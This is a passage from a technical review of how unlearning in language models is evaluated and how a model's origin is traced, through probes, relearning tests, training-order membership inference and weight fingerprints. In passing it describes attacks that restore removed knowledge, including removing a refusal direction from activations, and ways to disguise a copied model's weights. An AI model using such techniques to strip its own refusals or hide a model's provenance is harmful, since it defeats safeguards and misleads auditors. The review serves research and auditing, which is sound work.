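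Goel and colleagues divide the information in the original model's activations into *residual knowledge*, which is also available in the unlearned model, and *unlearned knowledge*, which is available only in the original. To estimate residual knowledge, they train one probe on each model and penalize differences between the probes' answers. The table shows their results, in bits, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

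| Method | Residual | Unlearned | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Retrained control | 0.002 | | |

Gemma and Qwen models gave similar results, with 0.07 to 0.45 bits left after unlearning, compared with 0.002 or 0.003 in the controls. Unlike the classifiers, this test has a never-trained control, and all the unlearned models scored well above it.

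The two parts add up to the total information in the original model. Every method started from the same original, so the sums should be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89. Errors of that size make the smaller differences between methods unreliable.

The control's low score is also puzzling. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that activations separate names a model has seen from names it has not, so one might expect a probe to sort the authors easily in the control, which had seen only the retained ones. Without an explanation, it is unclear what the probes respond to.

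Disturbed activations can hide recoverable knowledge from probes, as Deeb and Roger pointed out, so RMU's low score does not show that it erased the most. Goel and colleagues note that their estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is cause for concern, but a low one does not rule out a problem.

Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of two attacks, one that fine-tunes the model on harmless examples and one that removes a direction associated with refusal from its activations. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for the first and 0.45 to 0.56 for the second, higher in every case than for a standard membership-inference score. The measure therefore gives some indication of whether knowledge can return, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning.

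The probes can also be applied to single questions. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two probes give to "forget set", the risk score is

½(*p*₁ + *p*₂) · (1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂|).

For a question about one author's writing style, the probes gave 0.92 and 0.85, so the score was 0.82. For a question about another author's popular book, they gave 0.95 and 0.17, and the score was 0.12. A developer could have the model decline high-scoring questions, and this brought the RMU model's outputs closer to the control's. But calculating *p*₁ requires the original model, so a company using this safeguard after a deletion request would have to keep the model that still contains the data.

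### Predicting whether knowledge can return

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure changes in how strongly a model's loss depends on each weight. For a set of texts, they take the gradient of the loss for each weight, square it, and average over the texts. If *F* is the resulting list of numbers for the original model and *F*′ the list for the unlearned one, the score is

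‖*F* − *F*′‖ / ‖*F*‖.

Squared gradients are likely to be informative about relearning because they determine how quickly the loss falls in the first small steps of training. When the two-weight networks at (2, 0) and (0.01, 0) start to learn *y* = *x*, the squared gradient for *b* is 4 in the first and 0.0001 in the second. A model can also have large gradients simply because it now predicts the text very badly.

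Ataee and Triantafillou calculated the score for the forget set, for related text that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. They tested 12 unlearning methods on hazardous knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned 11 of the resulting models on 50 documents from the forget set for about 60 steps. Accuracy in the table is the average for biology and computer security, in percentage points. The original model's accuracy was 57.0%.

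| Method | Score, forget set (%) | Score, general text (%) | Accuracy lost | Accuracy regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATU, Obliviate and RSV | At most 0.08 | 0.21 to 0.93 | −0.3 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU | 7.05 | 0.24 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43 | 0.50 | 30.8 | 30.2 |
| NPO | 6.06 | 1.85 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| SimNPO | 6.56 | 2.20 | 18.3 | 17.3 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 0.22 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
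| LoKU with FILA | 14.21 | 12.20 | 33.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 | 15.26 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 2.81 | 11.40 | 31.4 | 0.2 |

Across the 11 models, the forget-set score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained (*p* = 0.030). Most of this correlation comes from the difference between methods that changed the model and methods that did almost nothing. Among the five methods from RMU to DPO, the rank correlation was −0.3. DPO had the highest score of the five and regained the least accuracy.

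The accuracy a model lost is a better predictor of its recovery. The first eight models regained what they had lost to within about a point, so their recovery could have been predicted from the drop in their scores without examining the weights. The structural score may partly track how much each method had suppressed. It also helps explain the last three models, which regained almost nothing. Their high structural scores on general text suggest that unlearning had severely damaged them, and their accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects, which fell almost to the level of guessing, confirms this.

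That pattern does not hold for Zephyr, where gradient ascent was also what Ataee and Triantafillou call "globally destructive", yet the model regained 16.5 points.

TRIAGE is even less reliable for identifying what someone removed. Of the nine methods that changed Llama appreciably, only RMU scored higher on the forget set than on related text. DPO scored 7.6% on the forget set and 17.8% on related text, although accuracy fell proportionally less on the related subjects. An examiner who assumed that the highest-scoring text was the removed material would have been wrong. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that the score measures change in the model, not whether the knowledge is gone. On TOFU, most methods barely changed the score, which could mean either that removing recently learned facts takes only a small adjustment or that the unlearning failed.

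The RMU results also conflict with the information audit. Goel and colleagues found less residual knowledge after RMU than after any other method, but here a short round of fine-tuning restored almost everything RMU had suppressed. Both results could be right, because the facts in TOFU came from fine-tuning and the hazardous knowledge came from pretraining. The probes may also have missed what RMU had hidden.

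TRIAGE requires the weights of both models, and each evaluation took two to three hours for models of up to 8 billion parameters. An examiner with that access could run the relearning test directly, which needed only 50 documents and about 60 training steps in this case.

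## Traces of pretraining that survive later fine-tuning

The order of a model's pretraining text leaves a trace that often survives extensive fine-tuning. A developer who shuffled that text at random can use the trace to test whether someone else's model derives from its own. This test can have a guaranteed false-positive rate, unlike a classifier that recognizes unlearned models.

### Reading the order of training

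Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, named their test after the palimpsest, a reused parchment on which older writing still shows faintly. The test relies on the tendency of language models to predict text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early. (Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar signal in activations, but this test needs only a model's outputs.)

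The developer samples passages from its training data, looks up the step at which its model saw each one, and measures how probable the suspect model finds them. The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of passages and *d* is the difference between a passage's rank by training step and its rank by log-probability. If later passages always fit better, ρ is 1. If order makes no difference, ρ is close to 0.

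Some passages are easier to predict than others regardless of order, so the developer also subtracts the log-probability that an unrelated *reference model* assigns to each passage. Here is an invented example with five passages.

| Training step | Suspect model | Reference model | Difference | Rank of difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.9 | −2.6 | −0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.1 | 3 |
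| 3 | −3.5 | −3.3 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 4 | −2.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 | 4 |
| 5 | −2.7 | −3.0 | +0.3 | 5 |

The suspect model's own log-probabilities have ranks 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, which gives ρ = 0.1. The differences give Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 0.9.

Five passages can be arranged in 120 orders. If the suspect model is unrelated to the developer's training run, the shuffle was equally likely to produce any of them. Only five of the 120 would give a ρ of 0.9 or more, so the p-value is 5/120, about 0.042. This calculation assumes nothing about the passages or how the suspect model works. For large samples, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a standard formula instead of listing the orders.

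The test's power depends heavily on the reference model. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model and 20 million tokens of passages, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a reference of the same size trained on nearly the same data. A poor reference weakens the test, but the p-value remains valid as long as the reference is unrelated to the training order.

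### Why ordinary membership inference cannot give a guarantee

In membership inference, a low loss on an article suggests that the model trained on it, but the article may just be easy to predict. The examiner needs to know how often models that never trained on the article would have an equally low loss. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can measure this for a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know the rest of its training data and could not afford to retrain it without the article. For much the same reason, relearning tests need a control model that never trained on the material being tested.

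A common way to estimate how often a method wrongly identifies an article as training data is to run it on articles published after the model's training ended. These mention different events and dates, so a method that separates them from older articles may only be detecting their age. Zhang and colleagues add that testing one fixed model doesn't show how the results could have differed if training had gone differently. Suppose that half of all models that never saw an article would have a loss of 0 on it by chance, and that every comparison article has a loss of 1. Accusing the developer whenever the loss is below 0.5 would have a false-positive rate of 50%, but the estimate from the comparison articles would be zero.

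Unpublished drafts aren't a safe comparison either, because once an article is published, other people quote it and a model can learn its contents from those quotes.

Earlier work had found practical problems with membership inference attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should judge an attack by how many members it catches while wrongly flagging at most about 0.1% of non-members, and found that most existing attacks did poorly by that standard. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that attacks often flag examples that merely resemble training examples.

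Zhang and colleagues propose adding randomness before training. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article and later rank it among all billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model was never trained on that number, its losses don't depend on which number the publisher picked, so the chance that the number ranks first is at most one in a billion.

A random shuffle gives a developer the same advantage without any change to the data. The actual order serves as the random number, and reshuffling the step labels shows what an unrelated model would score, with no retraining. The palimpsest test, however, shows only whether a model depends on a particular training run, not whether a given document was in the training data.

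The guarantee also requires that the training data was randomly shuffled. If a developer saved its cleanest text for last, any good model might fit the later text better, and the test would wrongly flag them all. Testing within a single shuffled stage of training avoids this. A dishonest developer could also sort passages by the probabilities the suspect model assigns them, then claim to have trained in that order. An outside examiner therefore needs a record of the training order made before the test.

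### Why counts of memorized text missed the effect

An earlier experiment found that the order of training data had almost no effect on what models memorized. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a set of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the exact order of their training data. They expected the models to memorize more sequences from late in training. To test this, they gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly.

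The number of memorized sequences per batch closely fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant rate. Biderman and colleagues concluded that the order of training data has little impact on memorization, and that a developer can't prevent it by placing sensitive text at the beginning or end of training.

Yet the palimpsest test gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Both experiments used 64-token passages, so the difference probably lies in what they measured. Counting only exact matches discards most of the evidence. If the probability of the correct next token rises from 0.300 to 0.303 while the model's first choice has 0.4, the model still produces the wrong token and the count stays the same. But the log-probability rises by 0.01, which can affect the rank correlation.

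Comparing the counts with a Poisson distribution also ignores the order of the batches. Suppose a model memorizes 1% of its training sequences, and this rate rises by about a tenth between the start and end of training. A batch of 512 sequences would contain about five memorized ones, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. The trend would increase that standard deviation by only 0.2%, too little to notice on a graph. But over the roughly 146 million sequences in Pythia's training, the second half would contain about 36,000 more memorized sequences than the first, 30 times the standard deviation expected by chance.

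The rank correlations are also small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. For an unrelated model tested on *n* passages, ρ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. A correlation of 0.01 could therefore easily be chance with 10,000 passages (*p* ≈ 0.16), but is strong evidence with 100,000 (*p* ≈ 0.0008) and overwhelming evidence with a million (*p* ≈ 10⁻²³). Biderman and colleagues' practical advice can still be right, because an effect this small makes little difference to whether a model memorizes any particular text.

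### What fine-tuning does to the signal

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested about 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training orders. The table gives p-values, each computed from 100,000 passages, for some descendants of the Pythia models trained on the full dataset.

| Further training | 1.4 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 12 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
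| None | 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴² | 10⁻¹⁸⁴ |
| Supervised training on helpful answers | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴⁴ |
| DPO (preference training) | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹³² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| Tulu instruction data | 0.33 | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ | |
| Financial text | 0.64 | | |

Preference training left most of the signal intact, and so did reinforcement learning in a 6.9-billion-parameter model (6 × 10⁻⁹⁶). Training on the Tulu instructions weakened the signal far more, and in the smaller model this test no longer detected it.

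Three descendants, all with 1.4 billion parameters, had p-values above 10⁻⁵. Their loss on pretraining text had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6 (a perplexity increase from about 20 to between 90 and 270). Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models went undetected only because they had become much worse. That may not matter to someone who only needs a model for financial text.

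The order of pretraining data also remained detectable after further pretraining. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the order from the first 70,000 steps was still evident after another 70,000 steps (*p* = 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶). In OLMo 7B, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after 544 billion more tokens (*p* < 10⁻¹⁰). The signal was weaker in a later version trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, where even 256 million tokens of queries only brought the p-value below 10⁻⁴.

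The order of training data leaves a trace that can link a model to its training run. Six unrelated models, including a Pythia model trained in another random order, had p-values above 0.1 in the test. The test also showed that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was probably mislabelled. It was supposedly trained on deduplicated data, but it showed no sign of that dataset's order (*p* = 0.91) and clearly matched the order of the full dataset (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰).

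Comparing models' answers is less reliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried an earlier method that does this, and it scored two independently trained Pythia models as more similar (0.80) than a Pythia model and its fine-tuned descendant (0.77).

### Testing with text alone

Many commercial services return text without probabilities. For these, the developer can give the suspect model the start of each passage and check whether it produces the correct next token. This test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B, using three million passages and one attempt at each. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test through a commercial service would cost about $180 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices.

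Testing published text is much harder, because the developer can't choose the prompts. One method counts the short word sequences that the text shares with each batch of training data, then checks whether later batches share more. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of text, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After 30,000 further training steps, the median with 19.2 million tokens rose to 0.044.

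Another method needs far less text but more computation. The developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times, with the data in a new random order each time, then checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original model. For very small models that write children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001. The method lost its statistical power after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as were used in pretraining.

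For OLMo 2 7B, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but this result is much weaker than it looks because the experiment had only two reshuffled models for comparison. With three equally likely orders, an exact p-value can't be lower than 1/3, so the reported figure depends on an assumed normal distribution whose spread was estimated from just those two models.

### Ancestry from the weights

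Anyone with both models' weights can compare them directly. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested four such fingerprints on pairs of models from different developers, pairs of different sizes from the same series, and pairs that share a pretrained base. The table gives the range of similarity scores for each kind of pair.

| Fingerprint | Different developers | Same series | Shared base |
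| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWM | 0.000 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.667 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| HuReF | −0.098 to 0.385 | Not applicable | 0.996 to 1.000 |
| PDF | 0.482 to 0.956 | 0.566 to 0.986 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Trace (new) | 0.032 to 0.622 | 0.451 to 0.930 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

All four methods detect a shared base, and two of the older ones separate models that share a base from unrelated models by a wider margin than the new method does. The new method is better at detecting models from the same series, which share a design and training method but not weights. It scores a random same-series pair above a random unrelated pair 85% of the time, compared with 66% for PDF and 26% for AWM.

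To measure what they call "spectral energy", Chen and colleagues take the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each weight matrix. They then correlate how this number changes from layer to layer in the two models, and average the correlations over the types of matrix. PDF correlates the standard deviations of the layers' weights, which is nearly equivalent if the weights average about zero. The improvement over PDF may therefore come mainly from how the new method combines the matrices.

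The score for models with a shared base hardly changed after fine-tuning, pruning or storage at lower precision, never falling below 0.997, and random noise didn't affect it. In Chen and colleagues' results for models in the same series, the score was unstable under noise for three of the ten pairs, although they report that these scores are stable. The score for two Gemma models fell from 0.617 to 0.029, which is lower than the score of any unrelated pair before noise was added.

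Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare the product of each block's outgoing and incoming weight matrices, *M* = *W*_out·*W*_in. In the networks they study, each block adds its output to its input, and training gives *M* an unusually strong diagonal even in unrelated models. They subtract that shared part,

*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)·*I*,

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal, *d* is the width of the matrix and *I* is the identity matrix. The similarity score is the average cosine similarity between the matching *R* matrices of the two models. It is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for independent ones.

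In tests on small networks, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from independently trained models. It also classified distilled students as unrelated, because they had started from fresh random weights. In a test on public models, it correctly identified three relatives of Llama 2 and seven unrelated models.

Thakur and Khoury's method gives a much weaker statistical guarantee than the palimpsest test. They call two models related if the pair's score exceeds every score between the reference model and a set of independent models. With *n* independent models, the p-value can be no lower than 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/8 for seven models.

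### Deliberate disguise

Someone who copies a model can change its weights without changing its outputs. *FNF* (2026) describes two ways to do this, reordering the neurons and rescaling the weights. For example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it can leave the outputs the same.

Reordering parts of a model defeats methods that compare weights position by position. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reordered parts of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that direct-comparison scores fell clearly, while five other fingerprints stayed stable. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues, which also changed very little under reordering and other linear transformations meant to disguise a model.

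Reordering neurons or rescaling their weights does not change Thakur and Khoury's score. For example, if the weights into and out of a neuron are 3 and 2, they contribute 6 to the product, and they still contribute 6 if rescaled to 6 and 1. Chen and colleagues' score does not depend on the order of the neurons either, but rescaling changes the sums of squares used to calculate it. Someone could disguise the pattern by rescaling each layer by a different amount, and Chen and colleagues report no test of this.

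A fingerprinting method can resist changes meant to hide a model's origin and still wrongly match unrelated models. CKA, which compares activations, is unaffected by reordering neurons, but *FNF* reports that it gives high scores even to clearly unrelated models.

### A shared origin and a removed lesson

Ancestry tests could expose a false claim of retraining. If a company says it deleted someone's data by training a new model from new random weights on reshuffled text, the new model should look unrelated to the old one. A similarity score of 0.997 would be strong evidence that the company had modified the old model instead.

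But a shared origin doesn't show what later training a model received, or which part of it someone removed. A model, a copy fine-tuned on dangerous material and a copy that had since unlearned that material could all score close to 1 with one another. The weight scores are also symmetric, so they don't show which of two related models came first. The palimpsest test does show which model derives from the other, since only a model that depends on the developer's run should reflect the random order of that run's training data. It could also come out positive for a model trained on outputs from the developer's model, because those outputs carry some of the signal.

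Chen and colleagues' second score, subspace alignment, comes closer to measuring later training. It compares the 256 strongest output directions of each weight matrix in the two models and measures how well the worst-matched ones agree. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of an instruction dataset, the scores were 0.976, 0.935, 0.903 and 0.889.

The score reflects how far the weights have rotated from those of the base model, and very different changes can produce similar scores. Three versions of Qwen3 14B, two with different supervised training and one with reinforcement learning, scored 0.360, 0.358 and 0.356 against their base. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.357 against its base after compression to four bits per weight, with no further training.

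A fingerprint designed to withstand attempts to disguise a model misses some of the differences that affect relearning. Rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves Thakur and Khoury's score unchanged, but it can change how fast the network learns. The two-weight networks (2, 0) and (0.01, 0) illustrate this.
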